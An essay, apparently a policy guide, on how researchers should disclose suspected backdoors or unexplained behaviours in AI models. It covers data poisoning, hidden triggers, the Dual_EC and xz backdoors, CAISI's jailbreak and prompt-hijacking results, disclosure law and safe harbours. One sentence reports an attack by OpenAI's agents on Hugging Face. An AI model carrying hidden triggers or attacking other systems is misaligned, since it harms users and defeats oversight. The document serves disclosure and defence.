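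CrowdStrike's finding needed to go to more recipients. At least two models showed the bias, people could already have been using R1 to write real software, and CrowdStrike couldn't rule out that DeepSeek was responsible. CrowdStrike had good reason to approach CERT/CC first and then notify DeepSeek and the main hosts together. The hosts could have warned their customers without taking a position on why the model behaved as it did.

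## When the developer itself is under suspicion

Anyone who notifies a vendor privately is assuming that the vendor is innocent. A company that made a mistake has good reason to fix it during the embargo, but one that planted the behaviour can use that time to delete records, prepare a denial or move the behaviour to a new trigger, while its customers go on using the model. The steps in a typical software disclosure don't address deliberate planting, which the finder of an unexplained feature can seldom rule out.

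### Possible sources of a planted behaviour

If someone did plant the shipping feature, it may not have been the developer. Resilience Media (2026) describes three ways to insert a backdoor: poisoning the training data, changing the model architecture and altering the weights. Several kinds of culprit could use each method.

| Possible source | Evidence that would point to it | Who can obtain it |
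|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Training guidelines that ask for the behaviour; the same behaviour across the company's models | Developer, though outsiders can compare models |
| An insider | A dataset or change that nobody approved | Developer |
| A state's demand | Written orders; similar behaviour in unrelated models from the same country | Developer and state, though outsiders can compare models |
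| Poisoned public data | Matching text on the web; the same behaviour in unrelated models trained on it | Outsiders, in part |
| A redistributor who altered the weights | The developer's original files don't show the behaviour | Anyone |
| Accidental learning | Ordinary text that accounts for it, such as the angry reviews | Mostly the developer |

The researcher should first check whether her copy of the model was altered, because she can do this alone. If she downloaded it from a third party, she can get the developer's own files and repeat the test.

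Company policy, an insider's act and a state's demand are much harder to tell apart. The same 500 training examples would produce the same weights whether a manager, a bribed engineer or a ministry chose them. Only records of who chose the examples could distinguish these cases, and outsiders know little even about the data itself. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* found no information about how Alibaba crawls the web for training text. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found a partial account that doesn't separate crawled text from existing public datasets.

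Comparing developers can still weaken some explanations. In May 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton tested four Chinese coding models and an American one in more than 2,800 trials. Three of the Chinese models wrote code with more security flaws when the user seemed to work for the US government, with an increase of about 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. But the fourth, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five, which makes it less likely that Beijing ordered Chinese developers to sabotage American code.

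Booz Allen said its evidence did not show backdoors or deliberate insertion, and called the results a snapshot from one experiment. This restraint is more credible because the company sells AI evaluation and government technology services, which gave it a commercial interest in finding a problem.

### Dual_EC, a suspicion that outsiders could not settle

Encryption software makes its secret keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. In 2006 the US standards agency NIST published a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, to which the National Security Agency had contributed. In a short talk at the CRYPTO conference in August 2007, *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, the Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson showed that whoever designed the generator could have kept a secret number that let them predict its output.

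The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them together. It keeps a secret number s, its state. At each step it calculates

r = φ(sP)

t = φ(rQ)

s′ = φ(rP)

where φ takes a point's x-coordinate and s′ is the next state. The output is t without its top 16 bits. Some number e satisfies eQ = P, but working it out from P and Q alone is infeasible. Someone who already knows e can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, recover the point rQ and multiply it by e:

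e(rQ) = r(eQ) = rP

The x-coordinate of rP is the next state, which determines every later output. About half of the guesses don't correspond to a point on the curve, which leaves roughly 32,000 candidates. A little more output eliminates the wrong ones.

The standard gave Q as a constant without explaining where it came from. Shumow and Ferguson could not calculate the secret number e for the official Q, so they substituted their own Q, for which they knew e. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. The experiments proved that a backdoor was possible, but could not show whether anyone knew e for the official Q.

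Their last slides kept these two claims apart. Under the heading "WHAT WE ARE NOT SAYING", they listed the claim that NIST had deliberately planted a backdoor. They did say that the generator's unpredictability depended on one mathematical problem, and that they didn't know whether the designer knew the solution. They also suggested discarding more of each output and generating a fresh random Q for each copy of the generator. These repairs would have helped whether or not the designer was guilty. The filter that replaces the shipping company's name also helps whether or not the developer is guilty.

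Schneier on Security's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* was less restrained, describing "a weakness that can only be described as a backdoor". But one writer in *Is there a backdoor in NIST’s SP800-90 Dual Ec pseudorandom number generator?* (2007) thought a backdoor was unlikely and talk of one was unfair to the NSA.

According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, other people had noticed the same attack before the talk without publicising it, and someone had raised it in a meeting of X9, an American standards committee. *Dual EC: A Standardized Back Door*, a later history, describes NSA control over both NIST and the national standards body ANSI. *Dual EC* (2015) covers how the generator escaped changes that would have destroyed the backdoor. If the account of NSA control is right, a private report to the standards bodies would have gone to organisations under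 the suspect's influence.

Users remained exposed for years. In September 2013, after new allegations that the NSA had inserted a backdoor, the security company RSA told developers to stop using Dual_EC, the default in its own BSAFE product (Cryptography Engineering, *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG*, 2013). NIST removed the generator from its draft guidance in April 2014 and from the final version in June 2015. Shumow and Ferguson were right not to accuse anyone, but a finder in their position should also tell users plainly to switch, since that advice doesn't depend on anyone's guilt.

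### xz, where a maintainer was the suspect

In 2024 the software developer Andres Freund found a backdoor in xz, a compression package used by many Linux systems. The backdoor affected SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote computer. The times below are US Pacific time.

- **Preceding weeks:** Freund notices that SSH logins are using too much processor time on a test version of Debian, a Linux distribution, and that a memory-checking tool is reporting errors. With the bad library installed, a failed login takes about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.
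- **Before publication:** He suspects Debian's package and sends a preliminary report. He then finds malicious code in xz's official releases and tells a private mailing list for Linux distributors. One distributor notifies the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and Red Hat assigns a CVE number.
- **29 March, 8:51:** He publishes his analysis on a public security list.
- **29 March, 9:28:** Liguori (2024), in *Re*, a reply on the list, warns that the suspect had the key used to sign releases and could have altered older ones too.
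- **29 March, 11:54:** Delalande (2024), in *Re*, asks for extra scrutiny of Linux kernel patches involving the same person.
- **30 March, 4:00:** Patrakov (2024), in *Re*, reports that GitHub has disabled the xz repository, which broke Freund's links to the evidence, and posts links to a surviving copy.

Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, wrote that he had not reported the bug to the xz project because of "the apparent upstream involvement". He thought that either the person who committed the code was directly involved or their system had been badly compromised. He considered a compromised system less likely, because the same person had discussed "fixes" for the resulting errors on several mailing lists. Freund gave his reason for suspicion and left the innocent explanation open, which is a good model for anyone who has to name a suspect.

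Bypassing the project did users little harm because distributors could replace the package without the maintainer's help, and the bad versions had mostly reached only pre-release systems.

Freund also had much stronger evidence of intent than someone who finds a strange feature in a model usually has. Someone had disguised part of the code as test files and put another part only in the release archives, where people reading the public source code would not see it. The script ran only when someone was building a Debian or RPM package, which Freund thought was probably meant to hinder investigators. The code then intercepted a function that SSH uses to check a login key. Freund had not worked out what the code was checking for, but it was clearly deliberate.

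Freund later agreed that private feedback had improved his wording, and apologised for publishing just before a holiday weekend. The broken links are a reason to copy all the evidence before telling anyone, since even a well-meaning host may remove it.

A request similar to Delalande's applies to models. Suspicion of one release naturally extends to the developer's other models and to models built from them, so those need their own tests. The AI company CTGT trained a model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that the new model acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs, which the DeepSeek model had denied, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. CTGT sells models trained this way, though not on answers from Chinese models. In CrowdStrike's test, by contrast, the bias did appear in a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

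### China's vulnerability rules

A report to a Chinese developer may also reach the Chinese government. In July 2021, three government bodies issued rules on security vulnerabilities in "network products", and the rules took effect that September. A provider's duties begin when it discovers a vulnerability or hears of one from someone else, according to *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021). It then has two days to inform the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. A foreign researcher's private email could therefore trigger this two-day deadline.

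Accounts of China's vulnerability rules often overstate what they require of people who find vulnerabilities. Article 4 bans "illegally" collecting, selling or publishing vulnerability information, according to the translation in The Hacker News' *China's New Law Requires Vendors to Report Zero-Day Bugs to Government*. That wording leaves room for lawful research, but The Record leaves out "illegally" and says that the article makes these activities illegal. The duty to report within two days applies to vendors. Article 6 only "encourages" reports from organisations and individuals, according to HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) says instead that anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government.

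Vumetric reports that China's vulnerability disclosure rules bar finders from giving details of a vulnerability to overseas organisations or individuals other than the product's manufacturer. Researchers also may not publish before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), according to B2B Cyber Security's account of an Atlantic Council study. An unexplained feature may never have a patch, so its finder might never be free to publish without the ministry's involvement. The study's experts also suspected that the ministry's database supplies state hacking groups with unpatched flaws.

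It is unclear whether these rules apply to a model's behaviour. They cover suppliers of hardware and software, according to Garrigues' *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products*. An official could reasonably argue that a model served through an app is software on a network, and that a trigger that makes it write insecure code is a security vulnerability. A developer could answer that the rules concern patchable defects, and that a learned tendency isn't one. The argument for coverage is much weaker for a model that gives bad delivery estimates.

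A recent case shows how cautious a Chinese AI developer can be. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Z.ai took down a public list of vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model, even though it had claimed that everything on the list was already public. Z.ai said it would publish future findings through state databases. The list covered vulnerabilities in software, so the case doesn't settle whether the rules cover the behaviour of GLM-5.3 itself.

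A researcher outside China should assume that MIIT could receive anything she sends to a Chinese developer within two days of her sending it. This hardly matters for the shipping feature, but if she sends a secret phrase that makes a model produce insecure code, a state agency could use it against foreign users before they have a filter. She can first send the developer a description without the phrase, arrange for the main hosts to install a filter, and then send the phrase. If the state planted the trigger, it already has the phrase, and withholding it from the developer protects nobody. A colleague in China faces a harder choice, since sending the finding to a coordinator abroad might break the limit on overseas sharing.

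### Developers and agencies elsewhere

Other governments also learn of flaws early and may have their own uses for them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to alert authorities to a vulnerability within 24 hours, but only if attackers are actively exploiting it. US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it for their own operations. Dual_EC is a reason to take seriously the possibility that a backdoor serves an American agency.

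A researcher should therefore choose which government body to tell based on whom she suspects. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has instructions to look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, and is also American industry's main contact in government. It is a natural place to report a concern about a Chinese model. If she suspects that an American developer acted for an American agency, a coordinator in a third country would be a better choice.

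Outsiders have more freedom to publish in some countries than in others. Colville points out that no comprehensive US federal law guarantees public disclosure of AI incidents, but the public learned of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents from its victim, Hugging Face, before OpenAI gave its own account. He considers disclosure by either the developer or the victim less reliable in China, where serious incidents go to the authorities.

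### Government tests of foreign models

Officials in Washington fear that Chinese models contain backdoors that could send out users' data, but no solid evidence has established this, according to Semafor. Governments mostly looked for other things in their published evaluations.

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading US models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, that model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The published findings do not mention a search for backdoors.

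CAISI's later work had a similar focus. It found in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in capability, and it measured how well Kimi K3 could develop software exploits. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its methods more fully. CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own servers. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against the model, but it never refused any of the ten exploit-development tasks. CAISI did not report testing for hidden triggers.

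Resistance to hijacking is poor evidence about whether a model has a backdoor. A hijacking test measures whether a stranger's instructions can divert a model, and a model could ignore all of them while still responding to a secret phrase. CAISI also tested with prompts that it or others had written, and these are unlikely to include that phrase.

Governments have restricted Chinese models. In *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), the House Select Committee on the CCP accused DeepSeek of sending users' data to China and covertly censoring answers. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, according to The Indian Express. Those concerns may justify a ban, but they shouldn't make a researcher think a particular strange feature is more likely to be a backdoor.

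An August 2026 article in Just Security argued that the presence of backdoors is measurable and belongs in standards for trustworthy models. Governments should test for backdoors, but calling their presence measurable is too optimistic, given how much Microsoft's scanner can miss. Published evaluations are also an incomplete record, since an agency that found a useful backdoor might keep it secret.

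### Telling the developer or going around it

The best reason to bypass a suspected developer is that it may destroy evidence. The seriousness of this risk depends on the researcher's access to the model. With open weights, she has her own copy, which the developer cannot change. If she has only API access, the developer can replace the model overnight, and nobody else may ever be able to reproduce the behaviour. The developer could destroy training data and internal logs in either case, but she could not have seen them anyway, so their loss matters mainly if a regulator or court might later demand them.

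Delay leaves users exposed, and a guilty developer has no reason to hurry. But an innocent developer can search its training data, and may be the victim of an insider or of poisoned web pages. It also deserves a chance to reply before a false accusation damages its business.

A rough calculation can help to weigh these. Let p be the probability that the developer is responsible, B the benefit of consulting it first if it is innocent, and L the loss from warning it if it is guilty. Consulting it first is worthwhile when

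(1 − p)B > pL, or p < B / (B + L)

Suppose a researcher has saved the model's weights, so that alerting a guilty developer would do only a quarter as much harm as consulting an innocent one would do good. She should then consult the developer unless she is more than 80% sure it is guilty. If she can reach the evidence only through the developer's API, and the harm would be four times the benefit, the threshold falls to 20%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why it is more important to save the evidence than to guess the developer's motive.

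Cohere set the task on a Friday and went public with its report on Alibaba's model the following Monday, according to IBTimes UK. There is no sign in the coverage that it contacted Alibaba in between. CNA reported that Alibaba could not immediately be reached for comment outside business hours. Only Alibaba could say whether its training environments had used that storage server. After publication, a researcher who read the raw records found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor, according to The Indian Express. Cohere had a reason to move quickly, since the model might have reached the server from a computer with normal network access. But Cohere already had the weights and the behaviour was rare, so giving Alibaba a few working days to answer one specific question would have done little harm.

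### Coordinators, sealed records and simultaneous notice

A researcher who distrusts the developer can give the evidence to a coordinator such as CERT/CC and ask it to contact the developer. The coordinator keeps its own copy and can confirm what the developer was told and when. If she suspects an insider, the report should go to the developer's security or legal staff rather than the team that trained the model.

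She can also make a sealed record before contacting anyone. She puts the report, prompts, raw outputs and checksums of the model files in one archive, adds a long random string n, and calculates

c = SHA-256(n ‖ archive)

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any file into a short code, and ‖ means joining the two pieces. Nobody can work back from c to the contents, so she can publish c or send it to a timestamping service without revealing the finding. If she later releases n and the archive, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the contents haven't changed since c was published or timestamped.

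The code cannot show that the record's contents are true. This is a particular problem with an API, because the developer could claim that the researcher invented the replies. An independent colleague should send the same prompts from a separate account and seal a second record.

Notifying the developer, the main hosts and a coordinator at the same time is already the right course for an urgent finding. Here it also keeps a guilty developer from getting a head start, while still letting an innocent one begin investigating. It doesn't suit a strange but mostly harmless feature, because telling more parties adds to the risk of leaks.

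In the shipping case, the researcher should seal her record before she writes to the developer. She should ask a question that the developer can answer from its records, such as which training examples mention the shipping company and who added them. If the developer quietly replaces the files on its download page instead of answering, others can compare the new files with her saved copy.

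## Legal risks and protections for researchers

A developer that objects to a researcher's questions about its training data can refer the matter to its lawyers. The researcher's legal risk depends mainly on whose computer ran the model. If she downloaded the weights and tested them on her own machine, she has not broken into anyone's system and has probably accepted few contractual terms, so most of her risk begins when she publishes. A researcher who uses an API, however, accepts a contract before sending her first prompt and runs all her tests on someone else's computers.

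### Terms of service and model licences

Anyone who opens an API account accepts the provider's terms of service. OpenAI's terms, for example, have forbidden customers to reverse engineer its models or try to discover their "underlying components", except where local law overrides the ban. Developers write such clauses to deter competitors and criminals, but the clauses also cover much safety research. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that these terms discourage good-faith testing because a breach can lead to a closed account or legal action. According to Goldman, in *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’*, the paper named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney among the companies whose terms often prohibited such work. Developers often revise their terms, so a researcher should save a dated copy of the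 ones she accepted.

A researcher is more likely to lose her account than to face a lawsuit. A developer that sued for breach of contract would usually recover little unless it could show that her prompts had cost it money, but it can close her account immediately. If she found the feature in a model accessed through an API, losing the account also prevents her from reproducing the finding.

Open weights come with a licence instead, and many licences are permissive. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy and change the files, so CrowdStrike had permission to run its tests on the raw weights. Meta's stricter Llama licences include an acceptable-use policy, and Meta grants no rights in the multimodal Llama 4 models to people who live in the EU. A derived model can also be bound by the licence conditions of the model it was built from, as DeepSeek's smaller Llama-based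 models are.

The EU's 2009 Software Directive allows a lawful user of a program to observe, study and test it while running it, to work out the ideas behind it, and voids any contract term that forbids this. The UK has kept an equivalent rule. But it is unclear whether a file of weights counts as a "computer program", and an API customer arguably isn't running the program. American courts, by contrast, have often enforced contractual bans on reverse engineering.

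### Computer-misuse law

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Researchers who run downloaded weights on their own computers do neither. API customers are authorised to send prompts, but it is less clear whether they lose that authorisation by breaking the terms of service. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. On that reading, sending a forbidden prompt breaches the contract but not the CFAA.

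Federal prosecutors are also instructed not to charge good-faith security research. Under the 2022 policy, announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, the researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to improve security. Violating terms of service is not enough by itself for a federal charge. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

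A trigger for insecure code fits the policy's definition fairly well, but bad delivery estimates fit only if the researcher can explain how they affect security. HackerOne, a bug bounty company, had asked the department for guidance on AI. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy is also weaker than a law. Legal experts warned, according to Krebs on Security, that a defendant can't rely on it in court and that it doesn't stop a company from suing. The department has archived the announcement, so anyone planning to rely on the policy should check the current Justice Manual.

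Britain offers researchers less protection. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised, and Parliament included no defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for people who find and report vulnerabilities, subject to safeguards. Researchers in Britain should check whether Parliament has since enacted one, and until it has, they should stay within the access their accounts give them.

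The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise intentional access that gets past a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor. Its preamble adds that a breach of terms of service should not be the only basis for prosecution. Protections for researchers vary by country. Belgium protects people who report vulnerabilities to its cybersecurity centre under set conditions, one of which is that they don't publish without the centre's agreement. The centre might never be satisfied that publishing an unexplained finding is safe, so a researcher who relies on this immunity could be barred from telling users about the finding.

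### Anti-circumvention law

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans people from getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc, even if they then use the work lawfully. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions. Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses of a class of works during the next three years, according to the Federal Register (2024).

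In the 2024 section 1201 rulemaking, academics and an industry group asked for an exemption for research into whether AI systems are trustworthy. Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records that they wanted it "not limited to security or safety", which would have suited research into an unexplained feature. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she wrote that the harms the supporters described "arise from third-party control of online platforms", not from section 1201. U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) confirms that the Librarian adopted her recommendations in full. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial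 Rulemaking* (2024), Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the refusal was not a judgement on the research itself.

The ruling's reasoning helps researchers more than its outcome does. If the obstacle is a company's control of its own service, then sending unusual prompts through an ordinary account probably doesn't break a technical lock. HackerOne takes a similar view in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, arguing that the ruling lowered the legal risk but fell short of what researchers had asked for. HackerOne campaigned for the exemption, so it had a reason to present the outcome as a partial success. The ruling also did not address terms of service, which were the actual problem.

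Openly downloadable weights usually have no digital lock, but a researcher who extracts an encrypted model from a phone app has to break one and would need an exemption from Section 1201. An exemption already exists for good-faith security research on computer programs, and Blaze and Bellovin petitioned in 2026 to renew it. The U.S. Copyright Office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*), so the security exemption will probably continue until October 2030.

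The same notice, issued on 28 October 2026, opened comments on ten classes of new, expanded or contested exemptions. Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due a month later. To have a better chance this time, supporters of an exemption for AI research need examples of projects that a technical lock stopped. Examples of projects abandoned for fear of losing an account would fail for the same reason as in 2024.

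### Defamation and confidentiality

Defamation law covers false statements that damage a reputation, largely regardless of how the researcher got access to the model. In the United States, a company that sues over a matter of public concern must normally prove that the statement was false. If the court treats the company as a public figure, which is likely for a large AI developer, the company must also prove that the researcher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility.

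English defamation law puts the burden of proving truth on the publisher, but under the Defamation Act 2013 a company must first show that the statement caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss. The Act protects an honest opinion if the writer indicates its basis, and responsible publication on a matter of public interest. It also protects statements in peer-reviewed scientific journals, unless the author acted with malice. That last protection doesn't extend to preprints and blog posts, where most findings about AI models first appear.

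CrowdStrike could defend its figures on insecure code by producing R1's answers. VentureBeat's claim that DeepSeek knowingly built in the refusals would be far harder to defend in a London court, because DeepSeek holds the records that could prove it. The type of access also matters, because anyone can repeat a test on open weights, but a researcher who accuses an API provider may have only her own transcripts to show a court.

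Some laws limit suits that companies bring to silence critics. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to let courts dismiss clearly unfounded cross-border claims against people who speak on public matters, and they had until May 2026 to put it into law. American courts won't enforce a foreign libel judgment that doesn't meet US free-speech standards, which helps an American author more than a British one.

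Confidentiality is rarely a problem with open weights, because the developer has already published them. American and European trade-secret laws allow people to study a lawfully acquired product to learn how it works, although in Europe a valid contract can remove that freedom. An API customer who accepted a ban on reverse engineering is therefore in a weaker position. Receiving training records leaked by an employee is much riskier, and a researcher should speak to a lawyer before opening them.

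### Safe harbours on offer

A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers or restrict their accounts for good-faith research that follows stated rules. In early 2024, none of seven leading AI developers offered a comprehensive safe harbour, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. More promises exist now, but most come from software security and are hard to apply to a feature whose purpose nobody knows. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that legal protections and company policies generally exclude non-security issues and "algorithmic flaws".

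| Offer | Who is covered | Does an unexplained internal finding qualify? | Is publication protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's disclosure policy | People testing solely to find a reportable vulnerability | Doubtful | Anthropic supports publication but wants to coordinate the timing |
| HackerOne's AI research terms | People testing an adopting company's own AI systems | Probably, if the company's programme includes it | Depends on the company's programme |
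| EU code of practice | Independent outside evaluators of signatories' most capable models | Yes, if it bears on a serious enough risk | Yes, normally after at most 30 business days |

Anthropic defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability, and expects researchers to do no more than they need to prove it exists. Someone who explores a model's behaviour out of curiosity and then notices something odd doesn't fit that description well. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate on timing. But researchers also need Anthropic's permission to tell anyone else, so a researcher who gets no reply may not be free to publish.

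IBM (2025) limits its safe harbour to testing or investigating "a security flaw or vulnerability". That wording would cover the trigger for insecure code but probably not the delivery estimates. OpenAI relies partly on a network of outside testers whom it selects and commissions, some for only five to ten hours a year. According to CyberScoop, this arrangement gives OpenAI tighter control over research than a public programme would.

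HackerOne introduced its AI terms in January 2026. According to HackerOne (2026), a company that adopts them agrees not to sue over good-faith AI research, to waive some restrictive terms of service, and to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim. HackerOne's terms cover unintended outputs and odd model behaviour as well as security holes, so they fit the shipping feature better than the other private schemes do. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* adds that a company shouldn't decide by itself whether research was in good faith, and can't withdraw protection retroactively.

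New HackerOne programmes include the older security safe harbour by default, but companies must opt in to the AI version, and doing so doesn't widen the programme's scope. A researcher can check both by looking for the AI badge on the programme's page and reading the scope. The AI safe harbour binds only the company that adopts it, and only for systems that company owns or controls. If Perplexity had adopted these terms, they would have protected someone who tested R1-1776 on Perplexity's API, but DeepSeek could still have objected to research on its underlying model. It is also unclear whether the terms would have covered a copy on the researcher's own computer, though she would have less need of them there.

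GitHub, the software hosting company, won't pass a bug bounty researcher's report to an affected third party until that party promises not to take legal action against the researcher. It also won't share the researcher's name without their written permission. AI developers should adopt the same policy, because a fault in one company's model may have come from another company's weights.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes furthest in protecting publication. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Signatories agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to these models, including versions with few safeguards, and to publish the criteria for choosing the evaluators. They also agree not to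 retaliate, by legal or technical means, against those evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results.

The conditions are that the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can't use that procedure to delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the finding, except in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase a systemic risk. That limit is about six weeks, close to CERT/CC's 45-day deadline for software.

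This rule is good but narrow. It protects evaluators who gained access under the code, while a customer who finds something through an ordinary account has a weaker claim to protection. A hidden objective might well count as a systemic risk, but bad delivery estimates for one company would not. Meta refused to sign the code, and DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list of signatories when the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. A researcher who suffers retaliation can complain to the EU's AI Office, but the code doesn't give her a right to sue.

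### Contracts that control publication

Outside researchers who want access to training data, internal logs or an unreleased model usually have to sign a contract first. It may let the developer read a draft and correct mistakes, delay publication for a fixed time, or refuse permission to publish. A single phrase such as "subject to prior written approval" can give the developer all three powers.

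METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of frontier models, said in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR added that no other report on its website had needed such approval. OpenAI had let METR see the model's reasoning, which ordinary customers could not see.

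That exchange is the best argument for publication clauses. A developer won't open its records to someone who could immediately publish trade secrets or customers' data, and without those records the cause of a feature may never be found. A short review also catches errors, because the developer's engineers are the people most likely to notice if an evaluator has misread a log.

A developer's veto over publication distorts the whole public record, even if the developer rarely uses it. Suppose that 20 evaluators test models under contracts with such a veto, and five find something worrying. If developers block four of those five reports, the public sees 16 reports, of which one is worrying, so the rate appears to be about 6% when it is actually 25%. Readers can't correct for this because they don't know how many reports were blocked. A delay with a fixed end doesn't create the same bias.

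A researcher should accept review and a short delay before publication but should not give the developer a veto. The contract should list what the developer may remove, such as personal data or a working attack, and should treat silence after the deadline as consent. It should also let her speak to regulators and to a coordinator such as CERT/CC at any time.

In the shipping case, the researcher found the feature in public weights and owes the developer no secrecy about it. But if she signs a broad non-disclosure agreement to search the training data, the developer might later argue that it covers everything she knows about the model. She should insist on an exception for what she already knew, which the sealed record she made before contacting the developer would prove.

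### Bans and threats on record

Researchers clearly fear retaliation, but the public evidence for it is thin. The speaker in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published by FAR.AI, refers to people losing access to their accounts "in many companies and cases". Stanford HAI writes that AI companies often suspend researchers who report flaws. No one has published enough named cases to support claims this broad.

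The best-documented case involves Reid Southen, a film concept artist. In January 2024, he and the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in IEEE Spectrum that Midjourney had banned him after he reported getting its image generator to produce near-copies of film frames, and had banned him again when he opened a new account. Southen later co-authored the paper by Longpre and colleagues that proposed safe harbours. His account may still be accurate, but because he also helped campaign for these protections, it isn't independent evidence of a wider pattern.

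A second case is closer to the study of hidden features. In September 2024 Ars Technica reported that OpenAI had sent warnings to users who tried to make its o1 model reveal its private reasoning. Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, said he had received one. OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep the reasoning private, and the warnings may have come from an automated system that couldn't tell professional testers from other users, but Figueroa's account was still under threat.

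Neither case led to a lawsuit, and neither involved open weights. There is no well-known example of a developer suing someone for a good-faith report about a strange feature in a model. But a large technology company may still enforce its terms of service against academics, as Facebook did in 2021 when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform.

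The shortage of cases is weak evidence that researchers are safe. Some people will have avoided risky projects, and others will have lost an account and said nothing, perhaps because they hoped to work for the company one day. The known cases suggest that researchers should plan mainly for losing their accounts. A researcher who studies a model through an API should therefore finish all her tests, and have a colleague repeat them, before she tells the developer anything.

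## Deciding when to go public

A researcher who has finished her tests and told the developer still has to decide how long to wait before making the finding public. People who report software flaws usually follow a standard deadline. That works when the flaw is real and the vendor can fix it, but an unexplained finding may not meet either condition. Publishing early would damage a company that did nothing wrong if she is mistaken, but if she is right, people will go on using a model that is hurting them while she waits.

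### Who gains from speed and who gains from delay

Credit in research goes to whoever publishes first. Finding a hidden feature in a famous model can bring an academic a widely cited paper or a security firm new customers, and either could lose most of that benefit if a rival publishes during the embargo. The sealed record that protects a researcher against a dishonest developer also helps her claim credit. If she publishes its short code on the day of the discovery, she can later prove that she was first, but she won't get the press coverage if someone else has already had it.

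Some researchers also publish early because reporting privately is confusing or slow. Longpre and colleagues say that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, and that the confusion contributes to a culture of posting jailbreaks on social media. The security researcher Shubham Shah, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), says that organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports because they are flooded with AI-written ones.

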